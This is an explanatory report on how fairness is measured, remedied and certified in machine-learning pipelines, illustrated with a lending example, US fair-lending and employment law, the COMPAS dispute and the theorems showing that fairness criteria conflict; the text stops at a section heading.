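# Fairness evaluation, remediation and documentation in machine-learning pipelines: what tooling can and cannot certify

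## Fairness checks in a machine-learning pipeline: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, for instance to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. Fairness evaluation measures how the model's decisions and mistakes differ between groups of people. The most important groups are protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law or the assessor forbids discrimination. When engineers find a gap, they may try to narrow it by changing the data, the model or the way a prediction becomes a decision. They then document what they measured and changed.

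Free software now does much of the calculation in a fairness check, and a company can show the output to a regulator, a customer or a court. The output then serves as a certificate, meaning a statement, based on a proof, a test or an assessor's judgment, that a defined object meets a defined requirement. For example, a lender might state that its model approves men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other. Whether that will hold for next month's applicants depends on much that happens before and after the calculation.

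### The steps of a pipeline

Engineers call the sequence from raw data to live decisions a pipeline. A lender automating its approvals, for example, collects records of past applicants, labels each one as repaid or not repaid, and trains a model to predict the label. It then sets a threshold on the model's score, releases the system, and uses it on people who are not in the records. A team can run a fairness check at any of these steps, but the faults it can find depend on the step.

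The fairness check at data collection is mostly counting how many records each group has. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, sort the sources of harm by the step at which they enter and call the fault at this step representation bias. Data from a smartphone app, for example, will contain too few older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. A model can perform poorly on a group that makes up 5% of the population even when the sample mirrors the population, because it has few examples of that group to learn from. The remedy is to gather more records from that group or to give its existing records more weight.

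Labels need a different check because a label is often a stand-in for what matters. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a health-care algorithm that was meant to find the sickest patients for extra care but predicted their medical costs. Researchers compared costs with other measures of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions, and found that the relation between cost and sickness differed between white and Black patients, so the remedy is to predict something other than cost.

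Collecting more data does not fix biased labels. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable job candidates, so he also collects more records of women. This makes no difference, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new records contain the same prejudice.

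Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much each fault matters. In the training data of seven datasets, they either removed some or all of the disadvantaged group or flipped some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then measured the resulting models on unaltered test data. Missing people did less damage than the field usually assumes. Wrong labels did far more, especially when other features revealed group membership. The damage was visible because the test data was clean, and a lender rarely has clean test data. If its historical labels are skewed, its test labels are probably skewed in the same way, and the check will pass a model that has learned the skew.

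Teams also prepare the data before training. A small choice at this stage, such as dropping records with missing entries instead of filling the gaps, can noticeably change how a model treats different groups. Black and colleagues found no tool that helps engineers trace such effects.

During training, engineers fit many candidate models and compare them on data held back from the fitting. They can compare each group's error rates alongside overall accuracy, or have the training procedure penalise gaps between groups' error rates. They need another set of data, unused until then, for the final test before release. For a loan, the finished model produces a score, such as a 70% chance of repayment, and the lender must choose the threshold above which it lends. Moving that threshold is an easy way to change every group's approvals and errors because it requires no retraining.

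After release, fairness checking continues as monitoring. Suresh and Guttag distinguish the development population, whose data is used to build and test a model, from the use population, the people the model is later applied to. The two may differ. Staff may also use the system in ways its designers did not intend. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, mentions a common shift in which a tool introduced to aid human judgement eventually replaces it. Possible remedies range from retraining the model to withdrawing it.

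Research has covered these steps unevenly. Black and colleagues searched about 1,000 papers from the fairness literature and found about 300 that dealt with a particular step. Those papers concentrated on the modelling step, with a heavy emphasis on remedies. There is less research to help people trace a gap to its cause, which is hard even for those with training. When the same researchers asked 37 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course to explain a harm and propose a cure, many could not connect the two. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data.

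### A lending example

The basic measurements all come from a table of counts. Suppose a lender's model decides on 1,200 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 200 from group B:

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would not repay, approved | Would not repay, refused | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 60 | 80 | 320 | 1,000 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 24 | 96 | 200 |
| Both | 612 | 68 | 104 | 416 | 1,200 |

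Five rates follow by division.

| Rate | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all applicants who would repay | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| Selection rate | share of all applicants whom the model approves | 620 / 1,000 = 62% | 96 / 200 = 48% |
| True positive rate | share of those who would repay whom the model approves | 540 / 600 = 90% | 72 / 80 = 90% |
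| False positive rate | share of those who would not repay whom the model approves | 80 / 400 = 20% | 24 / 120 = 20% |
| Precision | share of approved applicants who would repay | 540 / 620 = 87% | 72 / 96 = 75% |

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the number of people who got a loan and would repay it. The true positive rate divides that number by everyone who would repay, and precision divides it by everyone who got a loan. In group B the number is 72, which is 90% of those who would repay and 75% of those who got a loan.

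A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it would never learn which of the 484 people it refused would have repaid. It could calculate selection rates and, once the 716 loans it made had either been repaid or defaulted, precision. For the base rate and the true and false positive rates, it would have to estimate what the refused applicants would have done, so those figures would depend on an assumption as well as on data.

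Which rates matter depends partly on the harm. An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, as when the lender turns someone down. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others, even if it allocates nothing. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper on the company's fairness toolkit of the same name, gives the example of face recognition that does not consistently recognise people with particular skin tones. The lender could cause both harms. If its phone app checks identity by matching a selfie to a driving licence, and the match fails more often for group B, those applicants get worse service before the lender considers their credit. Error rates are the natural measure for the selfie check. For the loans, selection rates matter too, since a refusal has consequences whether or not the prediction was right.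 Microsoft also lists harms that neither kind of rate captures, such as a translation program that turns a gender-neutral Turkish sentence about a nurse into one about a woman.

### Using the trait, and unequal results without it

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and engineers have adopted both terms. Disparate treatment means using the protected trait to make a decision, for example if the lender adds ten points to the score of everyone in group A. Disparate impact means an unequal result from a rule that doesn't use the trait. A disparate-impact claim can begin with a difference such as selection rates of 62% and 48%, but it also requires that the practice lack a legitimate justification, and approval counts can't show whether it does.

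The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal agency that writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had long recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removes the test. The change takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule still forbids lenders from designing or applying neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for a protected trait to intentionally favour or disfavour a group.

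Disparate-impact claims survive under employment and housing law, where the Supreme Court has accepted them, though it has never ruled on the credit statute. In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expects the change to matter most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, because mortgage lenders remain exposed under the Fair Housing Act. Some state laws are also unaffected. The same table of counts can therefore matter legally for one loan and not for another. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29. Law360 counts this as the second suit against the rule in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

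### Why deleting the trait does not work

Removing a protected trait from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails to prevent disparate treatment because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as typical proxies in lending. A model trained to predict repayment will use any feature that improves its predictions, including a ZIP code that reveals group membership if membership is statistically related to repayment in the past data.

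One value of a feature can strongly indicate group membership even if the feature is a weak proxy on average. Suppose that 60 of the lender's applicants live in one postcode and 45 of them belong to group B. Among all applicants, the odds of belonging to B are 200 to 1,000, or 1 to 5. In that postcode they are 45 to 15, or 3 to 1, so living there multiplies the odds by 15. The average link between postcode and group might still be weak. Sharma, who works at the online lender Upstart, therefore proposes testing each feature at the value that reveals most about group membership and comparing the multiplier, known as a Bayes factor, with a limit that the lender sets.

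A flat cut-off on the share of group members would be simpler, but it would almost always miss proxies for the smallest groups. To reach a share of 95%, a feature needs a multiplier of 19 if the group makes up half of the applicants, and about 614 if it makes up 3%.

Features can also reveal a protected trait jointly when none does so alone, so a lender that examines its features one at a time could clear them all and still leave the trait easy to reconstruct. Ceccon and colleagues measure this by training a second model to predict the trait from all the other features. They score the model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the protected group above a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

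Deleting proxies as well is rarely a clean solution, because it usually makes the model less accurate. The length of an applicant's credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but also indicates age. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet Sharma notes that practitioners have agreed to accept them. A statistical test can measure how much a feature reveals about a protected attribute, but someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

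Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* stress that deletion also makes checking harder. Without a record of who belongs to which group, the lender has only the bottom row of its table, which shows 716 approvals among 1,200 applicants, or 60%. The two groups' approval rates are still 62% and 48%, but the lender can no longer calculate them. If the law allows the lender to collect the trait, it can avoid this problem by keeping the trait for testing and withholding it from the model.

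### What a certificate can be about

Software for these checks grew out of research on remedies. Work on fairness in machine learning increased sharply after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in the errors of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Fairlearn began as code accompanying a research paper on one way of training a classifier under a fairness constraint. When some of the researchers tried to bring it into industry, they found that few teams had the problem it solved and that many first needed to find out whether their systems treated groups differently. Measurement then became a core part of the toolkit. Other toolkits, from companies and universities, combine measurement and remedies in different proportions. Microsoft wrote in its paper on Fairlearn that it is not possible to "debias" a system fully or to guarantee fairness.

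If fairness itself cannot be guaranteed, a certificate has to cover something narrower. There are four candidates, and we should ask which of them each tool can certify.

The narrowest fairness claim is a number computed on one dataset. For example, a model might approve 62% of group A and 48% of group B in a set of 1,200 records. Anyone with the records and the model can verify this by rerunning the calculation, but the result can be correct without implying anything about people outside the dataset.

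A lender usually also wants to describe the population the records came from, such as everyone who applies in a given year. That takes a statistical argument and the assumption that the records are a fair sample. The argument is less reliable for small groups. Group B has only 80 people who would repay, so if the model had refused three more of them, the group's true positive rate would have been 86% instead of 90%.

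A claim about how a system behaves in use covers the model, the people who actually apply, the staff who override decisions, and every later update. Such a claim can quickly become outdated, as an investigation of Upstart's lending model shows. The company, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed on the investigation in 2020. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants, then tested models with many combinations of features in search of one with a smaller difference and similar accuracy. According to Black and colleagues, they found a less discriminatory model, but it was somewhat less accurate. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before the investigation ended.

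A certificate can also cover how a team built the system, including whether it examined its labels, kept the test data separate, recorded why it chose its threshold and had an outsider review the work. The evidence comes from documents and interviews, and it can cover decisions that don't show in the model's output, such as the choice to predict medical costs instead of illness. But a team can follow every step of a good process and still release a model with a large gap between groups.

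## Choosing what to measure

A fairness metric is usually a fraction, and someone has to define its numerator and denominator before software can calculate it. A lender, for example, must choose which decisions to examine, who counts as a candidate, which groups to compare, which recorded outcome stands for "creditworthy", and what kind of equality to look for. Any of these choices can change the result from a pass to a fail.

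### The decision, the people and the groups

A lender decides whether to approve each applicant's loan and, if it does, sets an interest rate and a limit. Two groups with equal approval rates may still pay different interest rates.

Who makes the decision also matters. In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But individual departments chose the students, and four of the six largest admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

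Deciding who counts as a candidate can be hard. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the law against job discrimination. Its *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers for employers, define an applicant as anyone who has shown an interest in being considered. People who withdraw no longer count, though an employer may have to justify a requirement that discourages one group more than others. The EEOC looks first at the whole selection process, from application form to final interview, and usually examines the separate stages only if the whole process has an adverse impact.

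Suppose 40 more members of group B had started a loan application but failed the selfie check, and nobody in group A had failed it. If the lender counts them, group B's selection rate drops from 48% (96 of 200) to 40% (96 of 240). An engineer who works from the credit model's records would not see those 40 people.

The EEOC compares men with women, and each racial or ethnic group with the one that has the highest selection rate. A procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex can still have one against a subgroup, but the EEOC considers this unlikely, so it does not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. For example, an employer with 100 applicants in each of four subgroups might hire 80 of the darker-skinned men, 80 of the lighter-skinned women, 20 of the darker-skinned women and 20 of the lighter-skinned men. The hiring rate would be 50% for men,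 for women, for darker-skinned people and for lighter-skinned people.

Checking every combination of traits would reveal the problem, but each added trait multiplies the number of subgroups and makes each one smaller. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard metrics often flag small subgroups because of noise.

### Criteria that compare groups

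The most common criteria compare one or two rates between groups. In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, Y is the true outcome (1 if the person would repay, 0 if not) and D is the decision (1 for approval). P(D = 1 | G = B) is the probability of approval for a member of group B, which is 48%.

| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Whose repayment the lender must know |
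|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 62% | 48% | Nobody's |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 90% | 90% | Everyone's |
| Equalised odds | True and false positive rates | 90% and 20% | 90% and 20% | Everyone's |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 87% | 75% | Approved applicants' |

The model therefore passes equalised odds, which includes equal opportunity, and fails demographic parity and predictive parity. As long as the groups' base rates differ, no useful model could pass all four.

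**Demographic parity** requires that P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B), meaning that the lender approves the same share of each group, whatever the reasons for its decisions. It needs only decisions and group membership, so the lender can use it even when it distrusts its repayment records. Its weakness is that it ignores which people in each group the lender approves. To raise group B's approval rate to 62%, the lender would have to approve 28 more people in that group. Only 8 of the people it refused there would repay, so at least 20 of the new loans would go to people who would not repay.

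Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. Conversely, a gap in selection rates does not necessarily mean unequal treatment, because it may come from a feature that is relevant to the task, such as education in a hiring model.

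**Equal opportunity** requires that P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). It tracks the harm of refusing people who would have repaid. **Equalised odds** adds the same equation for Y = 0, so people who would not repay also have the same chance of approval in both groups. This matters to borrowers as well as the lender, because a default can damage someone's credit for years. The disparity ProPublica found in COMPAS included a gap in false positive rates, with the program wrongly predicting reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

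Both criteria take the difference in base rates as given. If fewer people in group B repay because earlier lenders charged them higher interest, a model can satisfy equalised odds and still perpetuate that disadvantage.

**Predictive parity** requires that P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B), meaning that approved borrowers repay at the same rate in each group. The lender's approvals do not meet this requirement, because one in four of group B's borrowers would default, against about one in eight of group A's. But this repayment rate, called precision, excludes everyone the lender refused. Suppose the lender approved only 31 people in group B, of whom 27 would repay. Precision would be 87% in both groups, but the lender would have turned away 53 people in group B who would have repaid.

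**Calibration** applies to the model's score, S, before the lender sets a threshold. It requires that P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g, so that in each group, 70% of the people who score 70% repay. It tracks the harm done when a score exaggerates or understates one group's risk. Checking it takes scores and outcomes for enough people at each score level.

A calibrated score can still produce unequal precision. Suppose approved applicants had only two scores, 70% and 95%. Precision would be 75% for group B if about a fifth of its approved applicants scored 95%, and 87% for group A if just over two-thirds did.

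A calibrated score can also be very crude. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay their loans. A lender could give everyone in group A a score of 60% and everyone in group B a score of 40%, and the score would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 50%, the lender would approve all of group A and none of group B.

### Criteria that compare individuals

**Individual fairness** requires similar people to receive similar treatment. In a common formal version, two applicants' scores may differ by no more than the applicants do: |S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′), where x and x′ are the applicants' records, S gives the score for a record, and d measures how much the applicants differ in ways that matter to the decision. This guards against arbitrary differences in how two people are treated, which a group average can hide, and it needs no data on group membership or outcomes.

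The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how similar two applicants are. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts but live in different postcodes. Whether they are similar depends on whether a postcode should count, which is often the point in dispute. If the lender had an unbiased way to tell which applicants were alike, it could build its lending rule directly from that. If d is biased, a model can satisfy the criterion and still discriminate.

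**Counterfactual fairness** requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if their protected trait had been different. Let D(A) and D(B) be the decisions the same person would have received as a member of group A and of group B. For a person with record x in group g, the criterion is P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = g) = P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = g). This is close to the everyday idea of discrimination, and it covers discrimination through proxies.

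Nobody can observe both the decision a person received and the one they would have received as a member of another group. Changing the entry in the group column and rerunning the model is not enough, because a model that never receives that column will always pass. The engineer needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about how group membership affects postcode, income and the other features. Two engineers could test the same lending model on the same data and reach opposite results if one assumes that group membership affects only postcode and the other assumes that it affects income too.

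### The four-fifths rule

None of these definitions includes a tolerance, and real selection rates are almost never exactly equal. Many teams borrow a tolerance from US employment guidance. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's to get the impact ratio, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. For group B the ratio is 48 / 62, or 0.77. Approving four more people in group B would raise it to 0.81.

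The four-fifths threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under *Information on impact* (EEOC, 2010), the section containing the rule, federal agencies usually treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines cover employment decisions, so for a lender the threshold is only a convention.

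Even in employment, the EEOC says the four-fifths rule is a way to keep enforcement agencies focused on serious discrepancies and is "not intended as a legal definition". It gives exceptions in both directions. For example, an employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the numbers are too small to establish an adverse impact.

In another example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies would still find an adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. When most people pass, the ratio of pass rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails much more often than the other.

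The agencies preferred a simple ratio to a test of statistical significance because such a test is likely to miss even a large real difference when an employer hires few people.

An impact ratio below 0.8 does not establish that an employer broke the law. It is relevant mainly to the first of three steps in a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the person suing can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

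The EEOC may soon rescind its guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule rescinding the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the three-step test in place because Congress wrote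 it into the statute.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Equal opportunity, equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration all inherit any fault in the recorded outcome, and nothing in the calculation will reveal it.

The best-known case is a commercial health-care algorithm that predicted costs in place of sickness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) compared patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at an academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the places for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

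The program was designed to predict costs, and it did so well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* notes that its predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. A fairness check against recorded costs could therefore have found nothing wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes the gap between cost and need to unequal access to care: white patients are more likely to seek treatment, so they incur higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

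The lender could make a similar mistake. Suppose it estimates whether the people it refused would have repaid, and 20 of the 96 people in group B whom it counts as rightly refused would in fact have repaid. The group then has 100 people who would repay, of whom the model approves 72. The actual true positive rate is 72%, but the report shows 90%.

A team can at least look for this fault before training a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. To answer it, the team needs to know how the records were produced. An arrest record, for example, shows that the police detained someone, which depends partly on where they patrol. If several outcomes are available, the team can also compare them on a small sample. In the work on health-care datasets,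 researchers took 1,024 patient records, half from Black patients and half from white patients, and labelled them in turn by chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs. Such a comparison helps only if someone has recorded a better outcome.

### When outcomes are missing

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, just as an employer never learns how well those it rejected would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

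The lender can calculate how much the missing outcomes could affect the true positive rate. In group B it approved 96 people, of whom 72 would repay, and refused 104. If none of those 104 would have repaid, the true positive rate is 72 / 72, or 100%. If all of them would have, it is 72 / 176, or 41%. For group A the range is 59% to 100%. These ranges are consistent with the figure of 90% in both groups, but also with a large gap in either direction.

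The lender could narrow the ranges by checking whether the people it refused repaid loans from other lenders, although those loans may have had different terms and some people will have found no loan. It could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, which would give it real outcomes but also lead to more defaults.

Using only past borrowers to fill the gap is riskier. If loan officers approved only exceptionally safe applicants from group B, a model trained on those borrowers may overestimate how many other members of the group would repay.

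### What the criteria take for granted

Critics of technical fairness criteria object that they rest on assumptions the criteria cannot be used to check, such as that the outcome data is accurate and complete. An engineer who computes equalised odds also assumes that each person fits into one of the listed groups, that those are the groups at risk, and that the model's output is the decision.

The last assumption often fails when the stakes are high, because a person usually makes the final decision. Green and Chen showed participants a program's risk estimates for defendants awaiting trial, then asked them to judge the risk themselves. On average, participants rated Black defendants as riskier than the program had and white defendants as less risky, which a check of the program alone would not have revealed.

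A company can also abuse the variety of criteria by calculating them all and then publicly committing to one it passes. Our lender could advertise its equal error rates and never mention that it approves 62% of one group and 48% of the other. Choosing the criterion before seeing the results makes this harder. A criterion that suits one setting may also suit another badly, a point that *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* makes about medicine, where the patients and the consequences of an error differ from one use to the next.

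These are good reasons to distrust a blanket claim that a model is fair, but weaker reasons to stop measuring. Human decisions raise many of the same difficulties, including how to define merit and how to sort people into groups, and often leave poorer records. Statistics on thousands of decisions can also reveal a pattern that no single applicant could notice. The health-care study itself compared two groups at the same risk score, essentially a calibration check with illness instead of cost as the outcome.

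A narrow measure is most useful when others can challenge how it is defined. For example, a lender can state that its model approved 62% of group A and 48% of group B among the 1,200 people who reached the credit check in a given year. A critic who thinks the count should include the 40 people rejected at an earlier selfie check can then ask for their records and recalculate.

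## Why fairness criteria conflict

The lender's model satisfies equalised odds but not predictive parity, and for arithmetic reasons no choice of thresholds will make it satisfy both. Smola and Smola (2026) recall in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers studying educational and employment tests found such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS.

### The arithmetic

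Take a group with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates and PPV for its precision. The model correctly approves a share p × TPR of the group and wrongly approves a share (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio between them: for every correct approval there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. So

(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV

and, dividing both sides by 1 − p,

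FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

For group A this gives 1.5 × 0.148 × 0.9 = 0.20, and for group B 0.667 × 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.20. The lender can't change the first factor, which depends only on the share of the group that would repay.

Suppose the lender wants group B's precision to match group A's 87% while still approving 90% of the people who would repay. Group B's false positive rate must fall to about 9% (0.667 × 0.148 × 0.9), which is less than half of group A's. The lender would make about 11 bad loans in group B instead of 24. If it kept the 24 bad loans, it would need to approve 162 good borrowers in group B to reach 87%, and there are only 80. It could instead lower group A's precision to 75% by making 180 bad loans there instead of 80, but that would raise group A's false positive rate to 45%.

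Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to prove that when base rates differ, a yes-or-no rule with equal precision in two groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (1 − TPR). There are two exceptions. A lender that made no bad loans would have 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. If a lender approved nobody, precision would be undefined.

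That theorem is about decisions at one threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem about the scores themselves. It sets three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would not. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the available features predict every outcome perfectly. The theorem applies to scores from any source, including human judgement.

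Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If x is the average score of people who would repay and y is the average score of those who would not, then p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. For group A, where p = 0.6, this gives 0.6(1 − x) = 0.4y. For group B, where p = 0.4, it gives 0.4(1 − x) = 0.6y. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score is never wrong.

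Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a related reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the lender this is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the gap between 62% and 48%. The gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which would make the model no better than random selection. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore recommends comparing base rates before enforcing demographic parity. Calibrated scores can't satisfy demographic parity either, since they must average 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

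*Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined the combinations of seven common group criteria and found twelve that can be satisfied together but can't include any more of the seven. Seven of these combinations are pairs and five are triples, so no four of the criteria can be satisfied together outside the special cases.

Even when fairness criteria are compatible, a model can pass all of them and still fail another. Many group criteria compare groups on the average of some function of people's features, such as whether the model approves them. Smola and Smola prove that if the features are distributed differently in two groups, then for any finite list of such criteria that a model passes, there is another that it fails. This is true even when base rates are equal, although adding well-chosen criteria reduces the differences that can remain. The proof counts every difference between the groups, including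 ones that nobody would call unfair, so it doesn't show that every model is unjust. It does show that passing a checklist of these criteria isn't enough to certify a model as fair.

### The COMPAS dispute

In COMPAS a positive prediction is bad for the person, because it means a higher risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and looked for new arrests over the next two years. They treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk". These percentages come from their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

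| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third rows. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that precision was nearly equal, and other researchers pointed out that the score was roughly calibrated. Chouldechova checked both claims on the same data and found them correct. Precision was about equal and the error rates were unequal at every cut-off that anyone proposed using.

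We can use the identity to calculate how much of the gap in false positive rates any similar tool would share. If COMPAS had flagged 72% of white reoffenders with 63% precision, matching its results for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still 17 or 18 points below the rate for Black defendants.

The records also have faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its file, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake changes precision substantially but changes the error rates very little. Arrests also depend partly on policing, so if the police were more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, the base rates in the table and both sides' figures would be wrong.

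### How close the criteria can come

Few engineers need the rates to be exactly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must come close to having equal base rates or allowing perfect prediction. Their theorem doesn't specify how far a lender's data can be from both conditions when the tolerance is five percentage points.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that two groups with different base rates can have similar precision, false positive rates and false negative rates if small differences are allowed. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the arithmetically possible combinations. Across all pairs of base rates, there were 3,640 combinations when the groups' rates had to match exactly and 199,314 when they could differ by up to ten points. With a tolerance of five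 points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. Similar rates were easier to achieve when base rates were near 50%, when precision was high, and when fewer people were selected, since a lender with few loans to give can choose the applicants most likely to repay.

They then looked for suitable selections in five real datasets, with precision capped at 70%. In Taiwanese loan records, where 24% of men and 21% of women had the predicted outcome, they found one for every number of people selected. They found none in records of a Ukrainian school-leaving exam in German, where 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the predicted outcome.

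A model may be unable to achieve a combination that is arithmetically possible. Suppose our lender refused six more of the people in group B who would default and changed nothing else. Group B's false positive rate would be 15% and its precision 80%, so all three gaps would be within about seven points. But the lender would have to identify those six people before knowing who would default. Bell and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they searched for their selections. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) objects that this assumes a model that can label people in any pattern.

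Jiang and Dobriban instead adjusted the decisions of a trained model. On the COMPAS data they brought the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate to 5 points or less and the gap in precision to about 7. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. Even an adjustment chosen using the test labels reached only 62%, so a cleverer method would not have helped much. The difference between groups in how often a negative prediction was wrong, which they had not constrained, grew from 3 points to 15.

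Another approach is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, and it can hold alongside equalised odds in non-trivial cases.

### Which criterion should give way

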